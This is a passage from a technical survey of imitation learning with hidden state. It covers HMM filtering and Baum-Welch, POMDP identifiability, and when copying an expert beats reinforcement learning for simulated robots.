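\beta_n(s) &= 1, & \beta_t(s) &= \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s)\,O(o_{t+1} \mid s')\,\beta_{t+1}(s').
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\alpha_t(s)$ is the joint probability of the observations so far and the present state $s$. Dividing it by its sum over states gives the filtered belief. The backward quantity $\beta_t(s)$ is the probability of all later observations if the state at step $t$ is $s$. With $P = \sum_s \alpha_n(s)$, the probability of the whole recording, the two passes combine into

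$$\gamma_t(s) = \frac{\alpha_t(s)\,\beta_t(s)}{P}, \qquad \xi_t(s,s') = \frac{\alpha_t(s)\,T(s' \mid s)\,O(o_{t+1} \mid s')\,\beta_{t+1}(s')}{P}.$$

The smoothed probability $\gamma_t(s)$ uses the entire recording, and $\xi_t(s,s')$ is the probability of a transition from $s$ to $s'$ after step $t$.

The Baum–Welch algorithm treats these probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the model from them:

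$$\hat\mu(s) = \gamma_1(s), \qquad \hat T(s' \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{t<n} \xi_t(s,s')}{\sum_{t<n} \gamma_t(s)}, \qquad \hat O(o \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{t:\,o_t = o} \gamma_t(s)}{\sum_t \gamma_t(s)}.$$

It then repeats both passes with the new values. This is a case of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model to them. No round can lower the probability the model assigns to the recordings. Each round takes on the order of $NTd^2$ operations for $N$ recordings of length $T$ and $d$ hidden states (Chen, Chang and Mehta, 2025, *Differentiable Filtering for Learning Hidden Markov Models*).

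The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable sequence of hidden states. It replaces the sum in the forward pass with a maximum,

$$\delta_{t+1}(s') = O(o_{t+1} \mid s')\,\max_s T(s' \mid s)\,\delta_t(s),$$

notes which $s$ achieved each maximum, and traces these choices back from the best final state.

The table shows all three estimates for a recording of four sounds at the doors, with the moving prize and the correct probabilities.

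| Sound from | Filtered belief in left | Smoothed belief in left | Viterbi path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.850 | 0.840 | Left |
| Left | 0.953 | 0.763 | Left |
| Right | 0.524 | 0.237 | Right |
| Right | 0.160 | 0.160 | Right |

After the third sound, a learner at the doors could not tell whether the prize had moved or the sound was misleading. An analyst who also has the fourth sound can conclude that the prize had probably moved, because the path with one move is 3.6 times as probable as the path in which the prize stays on the left and two sounds are misleading. A single sound from the right between two from the left is probably misleading, because one misleading sound is 14 times as probable as two moves.

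Suppose Baum–Welch fits one probability of moving and one reliability to these four sounds. Its first round raises the probability of moving from 0.1 to 0.25 and lowers the reliability from 0.85 to 0.80. The probability of the recording rises from 0.042 to 0.062, but both estimates move away from their true values. Four sounds are too few to estimate these values well, so a better fit to them doesn't mean a better model.

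The same problem affects the choice of the number of states, because adding a state never lowers the best achievable fit. Developers therefore compare models on held-out recordings or penalize larger models. With the Bayesian information criterion, for example, they choose the model with the lowest $-2\ln P + k \ln n$, where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters.

### When the recordings are demonstrations

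In a demonstration by an expert who sees the hidden state, that state affects both the learner's observation and the expert's action. The forward pass gains a factor for the action, and the transitions may depend on actions too:

$$\alpha_{t+1}(s') = O(o_{t+1} \mid s')\;\pi^E(a_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1}, s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_t)\,\alpha_t(s).$$

The backward pass gains the same factor, and Baum–Welch can estimate the expert's policy $\pi^E$ along with the other parameters. When the learner acts, it must drop $\pi^E$ from the filter because its own actions are interventions, as the previous section explained. It keeps $T(s' \mid s, a_t)$ because its actions still affect the next state.

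Suppose an expert stands in front of the prize's door 95% of the time while listening. Starting from even odds, seeing the expert on the left multiplies the odds that the prize is on the left by 19, and a sound from the left multiplies them by $17/3$. Together they give odds of $19 \times 17/3$, a belief of 0.991. If the learner instead stands on the left for no reason and hears a sound from the right, its belief in left should be 0.15, but it will be 0.77 if the learner still includes the factor of 19 for its own position.

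Seeing which door the expert opens also lets an analyst identify which state means "prize on the left". The sounds alone are not enough, because a model with the two states swapped and the reliability changed from 0.85 to 0.15 fits them exactly as well.

A learner with a good belief can still act badly. If it averages the expert's policy over its belief, it still never listens, and if it averages the expert's values, it still waits. With a fitted model, the learner can plan, because the transition and observation probabilities define a belief MDP in which listening has its proper value. Planning also requires a reward function and a model of every action the learner might use. Demonstrations from an expert who opens the right door at once contain no sounds, so no algorithm can learn from them how reliable the sounds are, and the developer has to add recordings of someone listening.

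### A state of the world or an intention of the expert

A hidden state fitted to demonstrations may describe the world, such as where the prize is, or what the expert was trying to do, such as reaching for a cup or carrying it. The prize has a location whether or not an expert is present, so the learner should infer it. If the learner drew a side at random from its belief and acted as if the prize were there, it would do as badly as a copy of the expert. When the learner acts alone, there is no expert's intention to infer, so it can draw one from the fitted model and follow it, just as it could safely choose a side on which to pass a pillar.

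The fit alone does not show whether the hidden state describes the world or the expert's intention. To check, an analyst can compare moments with the same visible situation and action, and test whether the filtered estimate helps predict the next observation or the reward. If it does, the state contains information about the world, because an intention affects the world only through the expert's actions and should add nothing once the action is known. Smoothed estimates would invalidate this check because the algorithm computes them from the observations they are supposed to predict.

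A fitted state may also correspond to the expert's belief, if the expert cannot see everything either. *Belief dynamics extraction* (2019) fits a related model to the movements of a foraging monkey and interprets some of the model's hidden states as periods when the monkey was waiting because it expected a reward.

### Segmenting robot demonstrations

In robotics, the hidden states are usually phases of a movement. Kumra and Sahin (2018), in *Collaborative Robot Learning from Demonstrations using Hidden Markov Model State Distribution*, taught a two-armed Baxter robot by guiding its arms by hand. They recorded three demonstrations of stacking a cup, each containing about 18,000 to 20,000 values. Their program reduced each demonstration to 18 to 20 key points, such as sharp turns, and grouped these into 19 clusters, one per hidden state. It allowed only forward transitions between states,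 trained the model with Baum–Welch, found the most probable state sequence with Viterbi, and fitted a smooth curve through that sequence. A second task, moving a wooden block to another spot and back, used 21 states. The robot reproduced both tasks, but Kumra and Sahin report no success rates.

An ordinary HMM describes the length of a phase poorly. Each state continues with a fixed probability at each step, so its most likely duration is a single step, whereas reaching for an object takes a fairly predictable time. Tanwani, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing Robot Imitation Learning with Invariant Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, give each state its own distribution of durations. Their Baxter robot had to pick up a glass plate, avoid an obstacle and set the plate down. They recorded eight demonstrations with the plate and obstacle in different positions, trained the model on four and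 tested it on the other four. The model described each movement relative to both the plate and the obstacle, so it could adapt to new positions.

With seven states, the full model had 2,198 parameters and a mean squared error of 0.0026 on the training demonstrations and 0.014 on the test demonstrations. A version with 742 parameters had a test error of 0.011, but the difference is small compared with how much the errors varied between demonstrations. When the robot moves, the program runs the chain of phases forward from the starting position instead of inferring phases from later observations. This is appropriate because the phases are part of the plan.

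### Hidden options and switching goals

In hierarchical imitation, each hidden state is an option, meaning a policy for part of a task together with a rule for when to stop. If option $j$ ends in visible situation $x$ with probability $e_j(x)$, and $\eta(k \mid x)$ is the probability of choosing option $k$ next, then

$$\Pr(z_{t+1} = k \mid z_t = j, x_{t+1}) = \big(1 - e_j(x_{t+1})\big)\,\mathbf{1}[k=j] + e_j(x_{t+1})\,\eta(k \mid x_{t+1}).$$

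This is an HMM whose transitions depend on what is visible and whose emissions are the expert's actions, so the same forward and backward passes apply. *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (2020) gives guarantees for fitting such models with EM, and *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts EM to data that arrive over time.

Other work is about inferring the goals behind the actions. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by estimating a reward function from behavior, usually one for the whole recording. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) allows several reward functions and assumes that the expert switches between them according to a Markov chain. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the chain with a small recurrent network, PRISM,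 which processes the recording step by step and assigns probabilities to the goals.

Their test case is a simulated expert that gives up on a goal as its frustration grows. Each encounter with a barrier adds 1 to a hidden counter $c$, and the expert switches goals with probability $\min(0.15c, 0.9)$. A two-state chain cannot store the count. It predicted actions almost as well as PRISM but recovered the "abandon" goal less accurately; its error in state values was 6.12, compared with 5.60 for PRISM. A model with a single goal had an error of 6.74 on that goal but did best on the original one. The Markov property does hold if the hidden state includes both the goal and the count. Since the switching probability stops rising at a count of six, 14 hidden states would be enough if the transitions could depend on visible barriers.

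Sheng and colleagues then applied PRISM to recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth of 127 locations for seven hours. With three goals, PRISM found one reward function that leads to the water, one that leads to the entrance and one for exploration. Its average log-likelihood on held-out recordings was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method that handles history by adding past locations to the state. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for the mouse's actual move.

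That lead is weak evidence of better forecasts. At each step, PRISM's network receives the mouse's present action as an input, and its output helps score that same action. With one goal for each possible move, such a network could reach a nearly perfect score without forecasting anything. This may also help explain why the score kept rising as Sheng and colleagues added goals. In recordings of people operating a robot arm, it rose from −1.81 with two goals to −0.82 with six. They settled on four because further goals split the recordings into fragments too short to name. They could recognize the four as approaching or leaving, grasping, carrying and idling.

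### Learning how far a task has progressed

Hidden progress through a task is a state of the world because it determines what earns a reward. Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, use the example of an agent that must fetch coffee, serve it to a guest, turn on the television and go upstairs. The agent sees its square on a grid and whether it has received the reward, which comes only at the end, but it doesn't see which stage of the task it has reached. A task automaton is a finite set of such stages with rules for moving between them.

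Each hidden state is a pair of square and stage, so a grid of 25 squares and a task of five stages give 125 hidden states. Abate and colleagues first estimate how the agent moves on the grid. They then use one copy of this estimate per stage as the starting guess for Baum–Welch, with small probabilities of moving between copies. The developer only needs to guess an upper limit on the number of stages, because surplus stages appear as duplicates that are easy to spot. A final program merges states to recover the automaton. This step took 0.43 seconds for the largest example, though the fitting takes far longer. An older method based on logical constraints failed to find a five-stage automaton within 150,000 seconds, even on a grid of nine squares.

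The agent in these recordings moved at random and received rewards, and the episodes were long enough for it to finish the task in 20% to 50% of them. Expert demonstrations would contain less information about the task. For example, an expert who always fetches the coffee first never shows whether the order matters. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents a method for this harder case, which uses expert behavior without a reward signal to infer the automata that produce rewards.

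Even unlimited exploration can leave the task ambiguous. If every route to a required square crosses the same carpet, the recordings cannot show whether stepping on the carpet is part of the task. Abate and colleagues' program drops a feature whenever the automaton still classifies every recording correctly without it, which yields a simpler explanation.

### What the recordings cannot settle

Baum–Welch can stop at a poor solution. If the starting guess for the reliability of the sounds is 0.5, the forward and backward passes give both sides a probability of 0.5 at every step. The re-estimated reliability is then 0.5 again, so the algorithm stays there. Developers therefore try several random starts or build in structure, as Abate and colleagues do with their copies of the grid.

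Another difficulty is that two models may give the recordings the same probability. With the moving prize, two successive sounds agree with probability 0.696. A fixed prize with sounds that are 81.3% reliable gives the same figure, so we cannot distinguish the two models using only pairs of sounds. We can distinguish them using triples, because the first and third sounds agree with probability 0.657 if the prize moves and 0.696 if it doesn't. Spectral methods estimate the probabilities of single observations, pairs and triples, then use matrix algebra to recover a model from them, which avoids poor local solutions. Chen and colleagues note that these methods can return "probabilities" outside the range from 0 to 1, and often fail when there are more hidden states than possible observations.

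Sometimes two different POMDPs can't be told apart from recordings of any length. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, construct two that give every sequence of observations the same probability, whatever actions the learner takes. Each has three states in a row, and the learner can recognize only the left end. An action called "float" moves the state at random. In the first POMDP, it moves the state from the left end to the middle with probability 0.5 and back with probability 0.5. In the second, which they obtain by transforming the first, these probabilities are 0.526 and 0.475. The product is 0.25 in both cases, and the remaining transitions keep the observation probabilities equal in the same way.

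Shaw and colleagues' method is therefore designed to recover only transitions between groups of states that look alike. It builds a table of the probabilities of past and future sequences, with a row for each past and a column for each future. Under their assumptions, the table's rank (its number of linearly independent rows) equals the number of hidden states. The rank is 2 for the moving prize. If the prize switched sides with probability 0.5, the future would be independent of the past, and the rank would be 1.

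In their experiments, EM consistently reached models that predicted observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities. These errors matter little for the original task, since models that predict rewards equally well support equally good plans. But they do matter when the developer later assigns a reward to a particular hidden state, such as the middle of a noisy hallway. In the hallway example, a planner that rewarded observations instead of the state made unnecessary resets.

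### Guarantees for POMDPs in 2026

Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, give conditions under which a good fit does imply correct probabilities. Let $G$ be an upper limit on how far the fitted model's log-likelihood falls short of the true model's, $n$ the length of the recording, $m$ the number of possible observations and $d$ the number of free parameters. For long enough recordings, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total error in the transition probabilities of each action is at most

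$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{G + 2d\ln(2mn) + 2\ln(4/\delta) + 2}{n}},$$

after relabeling the states. The observation probabilities obey a similar bound. It applies to any fitted model, however the developer obtained it. If $G$ stays fixed, four times as much data roughly halves the bound. At a poor local solution, however, $G$ tends to grow in proportion to $n$, and the bound does not shrink.

The constant $C$ grows when the hidden states are hard to tell apart by their observations, when transitions erase information about the past, or when the recordings rarely contain some action or state. A learner that only listens for the moving prize satisfies all the conditions. If the prize switched with probability 0.5, the sounds would be independent coin flips and the learner could not learn their reliability.

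Zhang and colleagues extend the result to problems with more hidden states than observations, where the learner has to tell states apart by sequences of observations. The extended result requires that no two states look exactly alike, which excludes Shaw and colleagues' example. It also requires the past to carry enough information about every aspect of the present state. Without this second condition, the number of observations needed in some problems grows exponentially with the number of states.

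These results do not cover ordinary expert demonstrations. The basic form of the theorem requires a policy that depends only on the latest observation and takes every action with some minimum probability. Shaw and colleagues require random actions that ignore past observations, and their guarantee assumes unlimited data. An expert who sees the hidden state violates both sets of conditions and usually avoids most actions. Demonstrations can still help fit a model, but the developer needs exploratory data for the actions the expert avoids.

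### Networks in place of the model

Recurrent networks and transformers can learn to summarize the past without a specified set of hidden states. Chen and colleagues try a middle course between these networks and HMMs. Their Belief Net is a network that carries out the HMM filter step by step, with weights that directly encode the initial, transition and observation probabilities. They train it, like a language model, to predict the next observation. On artificial data it converged faster than Baum–Welch and recovered the correct probabilities even with more hidden states than possible observations, where the spectral method failed. But they train it by gradient descent, which, unlike Baum–Welch, doesn't guarantee that each round fits the data at least as well as the last.

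A transformer reads a window of past observations instead of updating a belief one step at a time. The window can be enough if the influence of older observations fades, which is called belief contraction. With the moving prize, two learners that start with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 that the prize is behind the left door reach 0.977 and 0.971 after four sounds from the left. With a fixed prize, the ratio between their odds never changes. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) uses a similar argument to prove that a short window can approximate the belief in an HMM whose observations are informative enough.

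The evidence on whether transformers or recurrent networks work better is mixed. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) cites 2024 work in which transformers learned certain HMMs less well than recurrent networks. In the mouse labyrinth, the transformer version of Sheng and colleagues' model with three goals scored −0.871, no better than a model with one goal, while the recurrent version scored −0.646.

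A network may still compute something close to a belief. According to the same 2026 paper, Shai and colleagues found that transformers trained on HMM data represent beliefs that a linear function can read out. For imitation, a developer would also need to know which belief the network computes. Training a network to predict demonstrations encourages it to treat past actions as the expert's. An explicit filter has a separate factor for those actions, which the developer can remove before the learner acts, but the network has no such factor.

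## Deciding between copying the expert and reinforcement learning

A developer with a simulator can use expert distillation, which means training an expert on the true state and then training a learner to copy that expert from observations. The alternative is to run reinforcement learning directly on the learner's observations, usually a stack of the last few camera frames. Distillation tends to be faster because the hard search for good behavior uses a short list of exact numbers instead of images. But reinforcement learning improves the reward that the learner itself can earn, while distillation trains the learner to imitate an expert it may be unable to match. Song and colleagues studied this choice in problems where observations reveal most but not all of the state.

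### Two kinds of error

Even a full history may leave the state uncertain, and a short stack of frames may omit something that the full history contains. Song and colleagues measure these problems separately. Decodability error is how far, on average, the belief falls short of certainty about the hidden state:

$$\varepsilon^{\text{dec}}_t(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[\,1 - \max_s b_t(s)\,\big].$$

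This is the probability that the best guess about the state at step $t$ is wrong, even with perfect memory. Belief contraction error is the price of a short memory:

$$\varepsilon^{\text{con}}_t(\pi; L) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_s \big|\,b_t(s) - b^{L}_t(s)\,\big|\Big],$$

where $b^L_t$ is the belief computed from only the last $L$ observations and actions, starting from a uniform guess about the state $L$ steps ago.

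Suppose the sounds at the two doors arrive without the learner having to listen. After one sound, the decodability error is 0.15. If the prize never moves, the error falls to 0.061 after three sounds and 0.027 after five. If the prize switches doors with probability 0.1 between sounds, the error stays above 0.118 no matter how many sounds arrive, but the learner needs little memory because old sounds soon stop mattering.

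Distillation suffers from both errors. With enough data, a copy trained on its own runs behaves as if it drew a state from its belief and did what the expert would do there. If the belief gives its most likely state a probability of $m$, the drawn state differs from the true one with probability at most $2(1-m)$, since they can differ only if at least one of them is not the most likely state. Adding this up over the $H$ steps of an episode gives

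$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon^{\text{dec}}_t \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert b_t - \tilde b_t \rVert_1\big].$$

Rewards are scaled here so that no run earns more than 1. The first sum applies to a copy with perfect memory, and $\tilde b_t$ is the belief on which the actual copy effectively acts.

Reinforcement learning needs the stack of frames to be nearly a Markov state, which is the case when belief contraction error is low. It does not involve predicting an expert's actions, so it avoids the mistakes that decodability error causes in those predictions.

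### When the history reveals the state exactly

Distillation has its clearest advantage when decodability error is zero. The deterministic filter condition, introduced by Cai and colleagues, ensures this. It requires that the first observation identify the starting state, and that the previous state, the action and the new observation together determine each later state. The condition covers problems in which the last $k$ observations and actions determine the state, even if $k$ is large and unknown.

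The method trains an expert on the true states and separately uses the simulator's records to learn a decoder, which works out each new state from the previous state, the action and the observation. The trained learner runs the decoder at each step and does what the expert would do in the decoded state. The data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without access to the states, the number of samples can grow as the number of actions to the power $k$, which is about a trillion for four actions and $k = 20$.

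The guarantee fails under even modest uncertainty about the state. Cai and colleagues construct a one-step problem with two states, two observations and two actions in which a policy that copies the expert stays worse than the best policy even with infinite data. If the observations are as informative as sounds that are 85% reliable, the loss can approach 0.075 when the maximum reward is 1.

To find out whether walking robots meet such a condition, Song and colleagues trained networks to predict the full state from the last one to five images. The errors were largest in the first few steps and never disappeared. For one robot, the networks were worst at predicting the angular velocities of the limbs, with errors of up to 0.82, where always guessing the average would score about 1. The error for the angle of an elbow was 0.006.

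### Observations that occasionally mislead

Song and colleagues therefore analyze a model that allows some uncertainty. In a Block MDP, each observation can come from only one state, so a single observation identifies the state. In their perturbed Block MDP, this holds with probability $1-\delta$, and otherwise the observation comes from an arbitrary distribution $E$:

$$O(o \mid s) = (1-\delta)\,O_{\text{block}}(o \mid s) + \delta\,E(o \mid s).$$

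The intended picture is a camera whose view is occasionally blocked. The free sounds at the two doors also fit, with $\delta = 0.15$.

With $S$ possible states, they prove that

$$\varepsilon^{\text{con}}_t(\pi; L) \le 2\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}.$$

Each extra frame multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{8\delta}$, so the bound shrinks with more frames whenever $\delta$ is below 1/8. When $\delta = 0.01$, the factor is 0.28, and with 100 states the bound falls from 0.45 for three frames to 0.036 for five. An earlier bound for a broader class of problems shrinks so slowly that halving it takes hundreds of billions of frames.

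Intuitively, good observations overwhelm whatever a learner believed before. Suppose there are two states, and each observation points to the wrong one with probability $\delta = 0.01$. One learner is certain of the true state, while another gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each correct observation multiplies the second learner's odds on the true state by 99, so its belief rises to 0.0098, then 0.495, then 0.990. Because the first observation barely narrows the gap between the two learners, the proof tracks the gap multiplied by the largest ratio between their probabilities for the same state. On average, each observation multiplies the square root of this product by at most $\sqrt{8\delta}$. Random changes of state don't undo this progress, because applying the same transition to two beliefs can't push them further apart.

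For reinforcement learning, this leads to an algorithm whose shortfall from the best possible policy is at most $(8\delta)^{L/3}$ times a factor polynomial in the size of the problem. A developer can improve performance by increasing $L$, but the running time grows exponentially with $L$. This algorithm is theoretical, and Song and colleagues ran a different one on their robots.

### Why randomness hurts the copy

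The prospects for distillation depend on how the state changes. If each state and action lead to exactly one next state, decodability error is at most

$$\min\big\{\delta,\; (C\delta)^{(t-1)/6}\big\}$$

at step $t$, for some constant $C$. A deterministic transition can move probability from one state to another but cannot spread it out, so each observation builds on the earlier ones, as with the prize that never moves. Added up over an episode of any length, these errors are of order $\delta$. For a version of the Forward procedure with unlimited data, the copy's total loss is at most of order $\delta$ plus $2H\sqrt{S}(8\delta)^{L/2}$. Apart from the order-$\delta$ term, this resembles the guarantee for reinforcement learning. The result is more useful as an explanation than as a forecast, since the proof uses $C = 1{,}728$ and the decay therefore begins only when $\delta$ is below about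 0.0006.

Random transitions can keep the state uncertain forever. In an example by Song and colleagues, a coin flip picks one of two states at every step, and the learner earns a reward for choosing the action that matches the state. The observation shows the wrong state with probability $\delta$. The expert always matches. Earlier observations carry no information about the current flip, so even a learner that remembers them all matches on all $H$ steps with probability at most $(1-\delta)^H$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 20 steps, this bound is 36%. The gap between the expert's behavior and the closest possible learner's is therefore of order $\delta H$, until it nears its maximum of 1.

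That gap is a difference in behavior, and the loss of reward can be smaller. In the coin-flip example, a learner does best by always trusting the observation, which is right 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning finds this policy easily because each step is a separate one-step problem. A copy reproduces the expert's average behavior, so it trusts the observation only 95% of the time and is right on 90.5% of steps. Song and colleagues note that the loss can grow to order $\delta H$ if a mistake leads to a state from which the learner never recovers.

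A copy that always took its most likely action would lose nothing in this example, because both mistakes are equally bad. But at the two doors, it would still open a door too early.

### Walker, dog and humanoid

Song and colleagues tested these ideas on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged walker run, a dog walk and a humanoid walk. They copied each expert with behavior cloning or DAgger. For comparison, they ran MrQ, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had trained the experts, on images without access to the state. Every learner saw the last three images, except in experiments that varied the memory. The team repeated each experiment five times.

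Without added noise, the simulators are deterministic, and DAgger achieved the best performance on all three tasks. It reached that performance in less time than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the expert. Behavior cloning was competitive on the walker but did worse on the dog and the humanoid.

Song and colleagues then varied the length of the episodes from 50 to 450 steps. After adjusting for length and for how well each learner predicted the expert's actions, the loss from behavior cloning grew strongly with the number of steps. The loss from DAgger grew less, probably because its learner practices recovering from mistakes. In earlier experiments on similar tasks, Foster and colleagues found that the loss depended little on length when the learner could see everything the expert saw. Song and colleagues conclude that errors in behavior cloning may compound more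 because of missing information than because of a shortage of data.

To make the dynamics random, they added normally distributed noise to every motor command on the humanoid and the dog, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and gave the learners two, three or four frames. Reinforcement learning overtook DAgger at the higher noise levels, and its lead generally grew with the noise. Extra frames sometimes helped reinforcement learning, though it then took longer to train. They did not help DAgger. These results match the theory's predictions.

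A more direct test of the theory was less successful. Song and colleagues trained networks to estimate the belief from two to five frames and compared these estimates with one from ten frames. The gap shrank only slightly with more frames, and adding motor noise barely changed it. The gap was largest for the dog, the task on which reinforcement learning came closest to the best achievable performance. The estimates used simplified belief distributions and the expert's runs, so they may not reflect the true belief contraction error. But a developer can't use such estimates to predict on which task reinforcement learning will do well.

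The perturbed Block MDP is also only a rough model of these robots. It assumes that most single observations identify the state, but a single image never shows how fast a leg is moving. It also assumes that misleading observations occur independently at each step, whereas a real object can stay out of view for many frames.

### What other comparisons found

Mu, Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on 16 simulated tasks, including object handling and walking, in *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They called a task easy if reinforcement learning on the true state mastered it within 4 million steps, and hard otherwise. DAgger did much better on the hard tasks and about as well or slightly worse on the easy ones. It also gave more consistent results and took less time on most tasks, although it did not clearly need fewer simulated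 steps.

Mu and colleagues partly disagree with Song and colleagues. Reinforcement learning was slightly ahead on most of the five tasks that Mu and colleagues took from the benchmark suite both groups used. One likely reason is that their critic received the true state during training, so reinforcement learning benefited from privileged information too. The two groups also used different algorithms. Mu and colleagues advise starting with reinforcement learning if it is known to solve similar tasks, and using DAgger if it struggles or if training time matters most.

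*PvP* (2025) reports a less favorable result for distillation on a humanoid robot with 31 joints. The copy stayed well below its expert's performance and did worse than a reinforcement learning method that used privileged information to shape the network's internal representation. The paper introduced that method, so its comparison is weaker evidence than a neutral one.

Developers can also combine the approaches. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), a humanoid robot first copied an expert and then improved through reinforcement learning on its own camera images. It learned to keep the objects it handled in view, which the expert had never needed to do. The combination worked here but not in PoisonedDoors, plausibly because a small change to the copied behavior was enough to get a better view.

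Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, combined copying with reinforcement learning in a driving simulator by adding a reward for staying close to an expert's actions. With each nearby car hidden half the time, the best schedule steadily reduced this extra reward over training and had an average return of 116.5, compared with 75.2 for reinforcement learning alone. But each figure comes from only three runs, and the guided learners saw a short history of observations while the plain learner saw only one.

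Distillation can even teach some forms of exploration. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) let a learner attempt a task, sometimes several times, while the hidden variable stayed fixed. They then trained it to predict the expert's actions from the record of those attempts. If the learner has already searched one of three places without success, the expert goes to one of the other two, so the learner stops returning to the first. Across eleven environments, their method earned about twice the return of the alternatives for a fixed amount of exploration, and needed up to 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning.

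This works when trying the expert's action is informative and a failed attempt is acceptable. It would not teach a learner to listen at the two doors. Even if the prize stayed in the same place across episodes, the learner would find it by opening a door at random in the first episode, not by listening.

### Choosing an expert that is easier to copy

Uncertainty about the state matters to a copy only if it leads to uncertainty about the expert's action. Song and colleagues therefore define the action-prediction error of an expert $\pi^E$ as

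$$\varepsilon^{\text{act}}_t(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\,1 - \max_a \sum_s b_t(s)\,\pi^E(a \mid s)\,\Big].$$

The probability that the best guess about the expert's action is wrong can replace decodability error in the bound on the copy's loss. If the expert always picks the same action in a given state, this probability is never larger than decodability error, and it is zero if the expert takes the same action in all the states the learner cannot tell apart.

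A developer can lower this error by changing the expert. Suppose a robot must pass through a wide gap. An expert with perfect control may pass close to the left edge from one position and close to the right edge from another that looks almost identical. If the motors are noisy during the expert's training, both edges become risky, and the expert learns to go through the middle from either position. Blurring a finished expert's actions would not have the same effect, because its earlier actions would no longer suit its later ones. Too much motor noise during training, however, may leave no safe path.

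Song and colleagues trained experts with motor noise between 0.1 and 0.5, then copied each one in an environment with noise of 0.2. Some experts trained with noise above 0.2 had a lower action-prediction error than the expert trained at 0.2, and their copies earned more reward, by a large margin on the humanoid and a small one on the dog. When the target environment had no noise, the expert trained without noise was the best to copy.

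Work on robot arms offers indirect support. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) used an expert that saw the shapes of objects as point clouds instead of being given their exact positions and orientations. This, combined with training that treated symmetric orientations alike, removed distinctions that a camera could not detect. Policies that learned to copy the expert from color images succeeded in 98% to 99% of simulated attempts.

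### Checks to run before choosing

These findings suggest that a developer whose simulator exposes the true state should start with the checks that require only supervised learning, before those that require training complete policies.

| Check | Favorable outcome | Unfavorable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the hidden state from the last $L$ observations | Low error: copying is the natural choice | High error: find out which parts of the state are unpredictable, and when |
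| Predict the expert's action from the same observations | Low error: the unpredictable parts hardly affect the expert, so copying can still work | High error: the copy will average over different actions, so try a smoother expert or reinforcement learning |
| Increase $L$ | Errors keep falling: give the learner more memory | Errors level off: more memory is unlikely to rescue the copy, though it may help reinforcement learning |
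| Increase the motor noise | The copy keeps its lead: copying is a reasonable choice for noisier hardware | Reinforcement learning catches up: switch to it, or copy experts trained at several noise levels |

The developer should measure prediction errors on the learner's own runs, which a few rounds of DAgger provide, because measuring them on the expert's runs can underestimate them. For continuous actions such as motor commands, Song and colleagues use the mean squared error between predicted and actual actions instead of a probability.

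A high error doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network may be too small, the data too scarce or the window too short. If a larger network or more data lowers the error, at least part of the error had another cause. Song and colleagues tried training a separate network for each time step and giving extra weight to the early steps. Neither made much difference, but they don't claim this shows that the state is undecodable.

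A low error is not always reassuring either, because it counts all mistakes equally. After three agreeing sounds at the two doors, the best guess is wrong only 0.5% of the time, but each wrong guess scores 110 points less than a correct one.

Predicting the next observation does not replace predicting the state. Haklidir trained five networks to predict what the car would observe next and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. With half the cars hidden, the networks soon agreed, because hidden cars appeared as zeros in both the inputs and the targets. The networks had learned to predict the visible part of the scene, so their agreement did not measure uncertainty about the hidden cars.

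None of these checks measures the value of an action that the expert never takes. Before the first sound at the two doors, both prediction errors are 0.5, which is a good reason not to copy the expert but doesn't show that listening would help. Developers have to look for such actions separately, for example by giving a learner the hidden information partway through an episode and measuring how much more reward it gets.

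## Changing what the expert teaches

More demonstrations or a better memory cannot teach a learner to gather information that its expert never needs. The remedies in this section change what the learner takes from the expert, or change the expert itself. Some need a reward signal, some need an expert that training can alter, and one needs prior knowledge of what exploration costs.

### Imitating only where the expert is predictable

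ADVISOR, the method that solved PoisonedDoors, needs rewards and an expert that can label the situations the learner reaches. Weihs and colleagues train the learner on a mixture of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, w(s)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\pi^E(s), \pi(h)\big) + (1 - w(s))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(s) \,\big], \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E(s)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{aux}}(h))}.$$

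CE is the cross-entropy loss of behavior cloning, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is a reinforcement learning loss such as PPO's. The auxiliary policy $\pi^{\text{aux}}$ trains alongside the learner by imitation alone, so it learns the expert's average behavior. Where the expert acts on information the learner lacks, the divergence is large, so the weight $w$ is small and the learner trains mainly on the reinforcement learning loss. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly $w$ falls as the divergence grows.

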